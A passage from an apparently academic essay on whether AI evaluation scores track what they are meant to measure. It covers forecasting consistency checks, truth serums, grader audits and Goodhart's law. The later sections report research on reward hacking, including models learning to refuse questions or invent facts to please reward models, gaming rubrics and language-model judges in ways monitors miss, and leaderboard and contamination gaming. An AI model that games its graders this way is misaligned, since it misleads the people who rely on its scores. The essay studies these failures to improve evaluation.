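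Philosophers disagree about whether such rounds bring a measure closer to the truth. In *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, Isaac (2019) says Chang thinks scientific progress cannot mean getting closer to the truth, because nobody can compare a measurement with reality except through other measurements. Isaac replies that agreement between methods with different assumptions is evidence of something in the world. His example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin obtained it from the random motion of particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan obtained a similar value from the electric charge on oil drops, where that random motion was only a nuisance.

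Isaac's argument seems right for such cases, because it is hard to think of one mistake that would lead both methods to the same wrong number. The argument gives less support to scores that share many errors, like the translation metrics Mathur and colleagues studied.

### Rewarding honest probabilities

Forecasting is the clearest modern case of a missing answer. The ideal is simply accuracy, and the answer usually arrives in the end. Once it does, evaluators often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

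Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q. The score that this forecaster expects from reporting p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when p = q. The forecaster therefore does best by reporting what they believe, which makes the Brier score a *proper scoring rule*. With q = 0.7, the expected score is 0.21 for an honest report, 0.25 for a report of 0.5, and 0.30 for a report of 1. If the score used absolute error instead of squared error, the forecaster would do better by exaggerating, since the expected error is 0.42 for an honest report of 0.7 and 0.30 for a report of 1.

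A proper scoring rule still works if the evaluator checks only some of the answers. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of asking experts whether ten studies would replicate. The experts have a reason to be honest about all ten as long as each study might be the one somebody repeats. The incentive fails when one of the possible outcomes would prevent payment. For example, an adviser who will be paid only if the firm survives does best by reporting zero risk of bankruptcy, whatever the real risk is.

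### Checking forecasts before the outcome is known

An evaluator who can't wait for the outcome can still check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. The two should add up to 1, so at least one is wrong. If the model bought bets at these prices, a trader could sell it a bet that pays $1 on each side, collect $1.20 in total, and pay out exactly $1 whatever happened.

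The model's Brier scores are also worse than they need to be. If the event happens, the two forecasts score 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 in total, and if it doesn't, they score 0.74. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.4 would score 0.32 or 0.72, which is better by 0.02 either way. So even before we know the outcome, we can be sure that the model has made an avoidable error.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned this idea into a test with ten kinds of check. They measure each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee against the model in a standard type of prediction market. For an event and its negation, with probabilities p and r, the guaranteed profit is

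−2 log(√(p(1 − r)) + √((1 − p)r))

For forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5, the violation is about 0.043. Paleka and colleagues count a violation of 0.01 or more as a failure, and forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 produce roughly that value. The measure penalizes the same gap more heavily near 0 and 1. Forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 have a sum that differs from 1 by 0.1, as do 0.5 and 0.6, but their violation is nearly six times as large.

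They tested whether consistency predicts accuracy on questions whose answers became known between May and August 2024, after the training data of all the models ended. One set had 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and the other had 1,000 questions generated from news articles. The table shows how strongly consistency violations correlated with Brier scores across forecasters. A positive number means more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

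| Check | What should hold | Forecasting sites | News articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | The same with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| And | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
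| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Or | P(A or B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

A forecaster who knows nothing and always answers 0.5 passes seven of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrase. It fails both conditional checks and the "but" check, because neither 0.5 × 0.5 nor 0.5 + 0.5 equals 0.5. Those three checks had the highest correlations on the news questions. A check that a forecaster can pass without knowing anything is probably a poor measure of knowledge, which would help to explain the pattern, although the low correlation for "but" on the other set of questions doesn't fit this explanation.

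The evidence that consistency predicts accuracy is promising but limited. The forecasters were based on only eight language models, so the differences between checks are imprecise. Better models may also just be both more consistent and more accurate. The models' error rates on MMLU, which involves no forecasting, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, not far below the correlations for the combined consistency measure. A second way of measuring violations gave higher combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66.

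Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by making them more consistent. For each question, their program collected the model's forecasts on logically related questions and adjusted the original forecast to fit them. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not become reliably more accurate or more consistent on other checks. Consistency therefore seems to be more a result of good forecasting than a cause of it.

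*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (Couteau, Melissaris and Paris, 2026) describes a proof system by Paradise and colleagues (2026). The system lets a verifier with limited computing power check whether a model's conditional probabilities approximately fit a single joint distribution, meaning one assignment of probabilities to all combinations of events. This test would catch many inconsistencies that ten types of check miss, but a model with a coherent and completely mistaken picture of the world would pass.

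### The Bayesian truth serum

When an outcome may never arrive, an evaluator may have only people's opinions to go on. The evaluator could pay people whose answers match each other's, but this rewards them for guessing what others will say. In Lehmann's example, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx", because few other people will know the species.

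Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to remove this bias towards the consensus. Each respondent chooses an answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. A respondent who chooses answer k scores

log(xₖ / gₖ) + Σ xⱼ log(pⱼ / xⱼ), summed over all answers j

Here xₖ is the share of respondents who chose answer k, gₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for that share, and pⱼ is the respondent's own prediction for answer j. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part rewards accurate predictions and is at most zero.

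Suppose a very large group of reviewers judges whether a proposed explanation of some puzzling phenomenon is convincing. They all know from experience that sound explanations convince 90% of reviewers, that unsound ones convince 60%, and that the two kinds are equally common. A convinced reviewer then thinks the explanation is sound with probability 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6, and expects 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of reviewers to be convinced. By the same reasoning, an unconvinced reviewer expects 66%. If the explanation is in fact unsound, honest answers give these scores:

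| Answer | Actual share | Mean predicted share | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing | 60% | 73% | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.28 |
| Not convincing | 40% | 26% | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.42 |

The majority is wrong, and the minority gets the higher score because more people were unconvinced than anyone predicted.

Honesty also gives reviewers a higher expected value on the first part of the score when they don't know which kind of explanation they have. An unconvinced reviewer can expect 0.17 for saying so and −0.12 for pretending to be convinced. A convinced reviewer can expect 0.02 for saying so and −0.33 for pretending to be unconvinced.

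These incentives hold only if there are many respondents, they start from the same background beliefs and update them correctly, and those with the same opinion draw the same conclusions about everyone else. Each respondent must also expect the others to be honest. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to deviate. But it would also be an equilibrium for all the reviewers to swap the meanings of "convincing" and "not convincing". A proper scoring rule rewards honesty whatever other people do, so Lehmann recommends against using truth serums where the evaluator can check the answers.

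The experimental evidence is mixed. In 2013, Ray Weaver and Prelec asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, and included some invented ones. People paid according to the truth serum formula claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than people in the control groups. This is a good test because the researchers knew which claims were false. However, surveyors often tell respondents only that honesty will maximise their score, so some improvements may come from that announcement rather than the formula.

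Lehmann reviewed over 25 methods of this kind, judges the evidence for them sparse and generally weak, and doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. One problem is that few respondents can understand the rules. One of the more encouraging experiments tested a simpler method, *reciprocal scoring*, which rewards people for predicting another group's forecasts. Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people ten forecasting tasks whose answers could be checked. Those rewarded for matching a group of skilled forecasters were about as accurate as those rewarded by a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat people who had no such incentive. But the participants had reason to think that skilled forecasters were close to the truth, so the result may not hold if two ordinary groups have to predict each other.

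### Certifying a score when graders disagree

An auditor may want to verify a company's claim about its model without repeating the whole evaluation, but the company and the auditor use different graders. Couteau and colleagues designed a protocol for certifying the mean score that the company's grader would give, even though the auditor can only use its own grader.

The protocol needs a limit on how much the graders disagree. Suppose their scores, between 0 and 1, may differ by any amount on a share ρ of the cases and by at most γ on the rest. The average disagreement is then at most

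κ = ρ + (1 − ρ)γ

With ρ = 0.02 and γ = 0.03, κ is about 0.05. Suppose the auditor must accept claims within 0.02 of the true mean and reject those that miss it by more than 0.17, a gap of 0.15. Disagreement can make an honest claim look worse by κ and a false one look better by κ, so the gap must be larger than 2κ. Here 2κ is about 0.10, which leaves a margin of about 0.05.

The protocol itself works like a search for a false entry in a set of accounts:

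1. The auditor draws a random sample of cases and sends it to the company.
2. The company grades them all and reports the total, which must fit its claimed mean.
3. The company splits the sample in two and reports a total for each half. The auditor checks that the two add up, then picks one half at random, and they repeat this until a single case is left.
4. The auditor grades that case and records a mismatch with a probability equal to the difference between the two scores.
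5. They repeat the search many times, and the auditor rejects the claim if there are too many mismatches.

The company has to state both totals before it learns which half the auditor will follow, so it can't choose to put a false total in the half the auditor will skip. Suppose it reports that 900 of 1,000 outputs passed, but the auditor's grader would pass only 700. However the company distributes the 200 extra passes, the search must end in a mismatch or a failed check at least 20% of the time on average. If disagreement is small compared with the gap, halving both the disagreement and the gap roughly doubles the amount of grading the auditor must do and quadruples the company's.

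The auditor can't use the protocol to certify the limit on disagreement, because it sees only the scores that the company chooses to report. If the company's grader would give a mean of 0.6 and the auditor's would give 0.9, a difference far outside the agreed limit, the company could imitate the auditor's grader, report 0.9 and pass. Couteau and colleagues therefore treat the limit as a promise that has to hold before the protocol starts. To test it, somebody would have to run both graders independently on the same random cases and compare the results.

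Even a perfectly kept promise does not show that either grader is right. If both pass the same faulty outputs, their disagreement is zero and the auditor certifies a score that is too high.

### When evidence from answered questions carries over

The other methods have the same limit, because answers can be consistent and still wrong. Changing 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the total error by 0.02 and leaves an error of at least 0.32. If an explanation contains a mistake that few reviewers can spot, more reviewers will be convinced than they predicted, and the truth serum will reward the wrong answer.

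Evaluators can partly get around this by testing a method on questions whose answers become known later. Paleka and colleagues did so with their 2024 questions, and they have also published 3,000 checks, which models can take now, on questions that resolve by 2028. But even if consistency predicts accuracy on questions about the next few months, and accuracy on those questions predicts accuracy on questions about 2028, consistency could still be a poor guide to accuracy about 2028. Two positive correlations don't guarantee a third.

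The history of thermometry shows how easily a method can fail outside its tested range. Mercury and air thermometers agreed well between 0 and 100°C but diverged at higher temperatures. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured kiln temperatures, which were far above those in Regnault's tests, by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, but according to the NYU lecture notes, Chang thought each of these was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. Their main strength was that they agreed with one another.

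Evaluators could test directly whether consistency tracks forecasting accuracy less well at longer horizons. They could ask many models today about events one month, six months and two years ahead, on the same topics, and calculate the correlation between consistency and accuracy once each set of outcomes is known. If the correlation stays about the same as the horizon grows, evaluators can reasonably rely on it somewhat further ahead. If it shrinks steadily, it probably won't hold for questions asked in 2024 about 2028. The evaluators should choose the consistency checks in advance and include models from several developers, because the best of ten checks on one small group of models may have come first by luck. Old questions would give faster results, but their answers may be in a model's training data.

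Some ideal criteria can never be checked directly, such as whether an untestable explanation is right. Evaluators could instead use past disputes that have since been settled, and give a model only what people knew at the time. But settled disputes are a biased sample. Many ended because the evidence was fairly easy to obtain and interpret, and a method that does well on those may do badly on disputes that remain open. A better test would be disputes that a new instrument unexpectedly settled after decades of disagreement, because the earlier evidence had not been enough to resolve them.

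## Whether scores keep tracking the ideal under optimisation

A score that passes every check can still stop tracking the ideal once people start to optimise for it. Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. Students who study for a good exam may learn the subject, so the popular version of the law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is too strong. The important questions are how much of the gain in the score is also a gain in the ideal, and whether that share shrinks as the pressure to raise the score grows.

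### Four ways for a score and its ideal to come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: choosing the highest scores also means choosing the luckiest errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone. The tallest candidates will probably be better than average, but not the best.
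- *Extremal*: selection reaches extreme cases where the usual relationship no longer holds. An instrument may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop predicting damage.
- *Causal*: an intervention changes the relationship. Two school tests correlate partly because some pupils are better at taking tests. If a teacher trains everyone in test-taking, the correlation will probably fall.
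- *Adversarial*: people with other goals exploit the score. In a possibly untrue story from colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras.

### Selecting for a high score

The regressional mechanism is the easiest to calculate. Let a score be the ideal value plus an independent error, both normally distributed with mean 0. Then

expected ideal value = score × variance of ideal / (variance of ideal + variance of error)

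If the variances are equal, a system selected for a score of 3 has an expected ideal value of 1.5, and one selected for a score of 6 has an expected ideal value of 3. The score is twice the expected ideal value in both cases, but systems with higher scores still have higher expected ideal values.

Selection also weakens the correlation. Across all systems in this example, the score correlates 0.71 with the ideal. Among the top 2.3%, the correlation is only 0.32, although the errors are no larger. Weak systems similarly inflated the correlations of some translation metrics.

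These results depend on extreme errors being very rare. Suppose ideal values have a standard deviation of 1, and a grader is perfectly accurate except that it gives 10 extra points to one output in 1,000. Outputs that score above 3 have an average ideal value of 1.9, compared with 3.3 for a perfect grader. Nearly all outputs that score above 6 do so because of the extra points, so their average ideal value is about 0, no better than that of random outputs.

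Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result about how a score's error affects optimisation. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential function. If the error is independent of the ideal value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the gain in expected ideal value shrinks towards zero as the required score rises. If the error's tail is light enough and the ideal value has no upper limit, the expected ideal value keeps rising. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless and strong when it is harmful.

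Developers often penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour during training. They measure the distance by the *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the new and old models give to the same outputs. This penalty may not help against heavy-tailed errors, because a model can greatly raise its average score by producing a few extremely overrated outputs slightly more often. Kwa and colleagues tested two scoring models and found mostly light tails, which is somewhat reassuring. But their favourable result for light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which they doubt holds in practice.

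### Replacing human judges with a reference model

A *reward model* predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and developers use its scores to train language models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this training goes too far. Collecting enough human verdicts would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train and test smaller reward models. They then optimised answers against the small models and tracked the scores from both the small models and the large one.

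They compared two methods. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the reference score R:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at R = 1.25 when d = 2.5, then falls. Since the KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, reaching that peak takes about 1,400 answers per question. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

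Larger reward models led to higher reference scores. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its reference score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. Independent normal noise can't explain why the curves fall, because in the simple example above a higher score always means a higher expected ideal value. The decline can also happen without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences.

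### Newer models, rubrics and judges

Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 generation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, their theory says that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

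√min(log M, K)

More comparisons make it safe to optimise further, but with quickly diminishing returns. If the amount of data is the limit, 500 times as many comparisons raise the achievable gain by roughly 40%. The experiments barely distinguish growth with √log M from growth with log M, but they clearly rule out growth in proportion to M. Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted existing answers, so they did not test what happens when training changes the model.

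In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models with one to two billion parameters each. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was not matched by a gain in the reference score. The reference score levelled off rather than falling, which they attribute to the penalty on KL divergence.

The average stayed level, but performance on some questions declined seriously. Before this training, a Llama model answered 35% of simple factual questions correctly and left 21% unanswered. After training against a Llama-based reward model, it answered 2% correctly and left 98% unanswered, usually explaining how to look up the answer. Models trained against a Qwen-based reward model instead invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95%. Neither reward model could check facts, so the language models learned to give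 the kinds of answers each one scored highly instead of accurate answers.

Rubrics have a similar weakness. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with either a weak or a strong language model as the grader. Every 25 steps, they took the rubric criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied and calculated the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

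A stronger grader did not fix the rubric's flaws. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original on 85.8% of questions. Without the rubric, it preferred the original on 78.4%, and rated the trained model's answers as more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. A plausible cause is that about 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this by changing the weights.

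A model can exploit a judge without producing strange outputs. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), models trained against language-model judges on school maths problems learned to get credit for ordinary wrong solutions. A monitor that checks only for suspicious text would probably miss these solutions.

### When a whole field aims for the same score

Competition between developers can distort a score even if nobody trains on it. On Chatbot Arena, users compare anonymous answers from two models, and their votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

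Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the competing developer Cohere, submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The difference is well within the margin of error, but a company that is allowed to hide the lower score benefits from it. If random error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical copies will score about 20 points too high on average. Real versions also differ in quality, so private testing selects for better models as well as lucky scores.

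Companies can also train on the users' questions. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult Arena questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its MMLU accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. This suggests that the gain was specific to Arena-style questions, though the model may really have become better at answering them.

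Contamination distorts scores more directly. If a model has memorised a share c of the items and has accuracy a on the rest, it scores c + (1 − c)a. A model with a true accuracy of 60% that has memorised 20% of the items scores 68% and beats an uncontaminated model with 65%. Outsiders often can't check whether this has happened. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, point out that OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and promised only verbally not to train on it. This left other people with little basis for trusting the score, though it isn't evidence that OpenAI broke the promise.

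Repeated use of public tests has nevertheless often done less harm than researchers feared. On the re-created ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets, models kept nearly the same order after years of competition on the originals. This is partly because luck adds little to a score on a large test. If 1,000 models, each with a true accuracy of 90% and independent errors, are tested on 10,000 images, the luckiest will score only about 1 point too high. Researchers can inflate scores by more than this if they adapt each design to earlier results, but the re-created sets showed little sign of it. Memorising answers can raise a score much further than luck can, so the image results are only weak reassurance about language models whose training text may contain the tests.

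A benchmark can also become uninformative because the best models' scores are too close together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call this *saturation* and found a high degree of it in 29 of 60 language benchmarks. Their index is

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 88%. The usual standard error is 1.4 percentage points, which gives a low saturation of 0.13. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, about 32 here. This raises the standard error to 7.9 points and saturation to 0.94, which they class as very high. They sort benchmarks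 into five saturation categories, and only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category when they used the actual number of questions instead, although the order of the benchmarks changed little.

A saturated score can still be valid. If the benchmark is sound, the models may have mastered the task. The score then still supports the claim that they can do it, but no longer helps anyone choose between them.

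### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Hiding test items stops models from memorising them, but not from practising on similar tasks. The ARC designers suspect that such practice inflated earlier ARC scores. Akhtar and colleagues found no difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of their 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence that secrecy doesn't help. They also studied how close together the top scores were, not whether those scores were correct.

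Renewing the tasks should help more if the new ones differ enough from the old. Akhtar and colleagues recommend regular updates but did not measure their effect. A steady supply of new questions isn't always enough, because some may repeat earlier ones. Of the questions Singh and colleagues received through Chatbot Arena in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January.

The most direct comparison of remedies comes from Wang and colleagues. In some training runs, they replaced the proxy score with the reference score for a random share of outputs, and subtracted a fine if the proxy had overrated the output by too much. They made the fine smaller when checks were more frequent, so that the share of outputs checked times the size of the fine stayed the same. Since the reference score was now part of training, they used judges from another model family to compare the final answers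 with those from before training:

| Remedy | Win rate against the model before training |
|---|---|
| None | 66.6% |
| Random checks on 2% of outputs, large fines | 67.2% |
| Random checks on 20% of outputs, small fines | 71.4% |
| Checks where two reward models disagree strongly | 73.1% |
| Penalty for long answers | 60.4% |
| Lower of two proxy scores | 61.4% |

Frequent checks with small penalties worked better than rare checks with large ones, perhaps because rare, large penalties make training erratic. The targeted checks covered about 8% of outputs. The model may have learned to stay just below the level of disagreement that triggers a check, but the evidence is slight and could be chance.

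Using several scores at once did worse here than applying no remedy. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining reward models helped, so the result may be specific to taking the lower of these two scores. Of the four remedies, repeated checks have the strongest support, but the evidence comes from small models and only two or three training runs per remedy.

### How to tell that a score has stopped tracking

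A gap between the proxy and reference scores isn't enough, because a score that always overstates gains by a factor of two can still be useful. Evaluators should instead calculate, for each stage of training,

tracking rate = gain in reference score / gain in proxy score

If the rate is steady and positive, evaluators can correct for the exaggeration. A rate near zero means further optimisation is useless, and a negative rate means it is harmful. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a fixed bias in either judge cannot make the reference score fall while the proxy score rises, so that pattern is stronger evidence than a large gap between the scores. Evaluators should also calculate the rate separately for different kinds of question, because the average in Wang and colleagues' results stayed level while factual accuracy collapsed.

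Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no reference judge. They have the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much the probability it assigns to those answers drops when the rubric is removed. This drop shrinks as the model learns the rubric. With the weak grader, it stopped shrinking around when the panel's score peaked, while the grader's own score kept rising. Developers can use the signal to help decide when to stop training, but not to find what the rubric leaves out. With the strong grader, the drop kept shrinking even though the panel preferred the original model when judging without the rubric.

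The designers of a public benchmark could split its items at random before release, publish one half and keep the other sealed. Because the halves are equally hard, scores that rise faster on the published half would suggest memorisation or tuning to particular items. If scores on both halves rise together, the cause could still be practice on the test's general style. The designers can check for this with tasks in a different style, as for ARC. If later models improve on both halves but not on those tasks, the benchmark no longer tracks the ability it was meant to measure.
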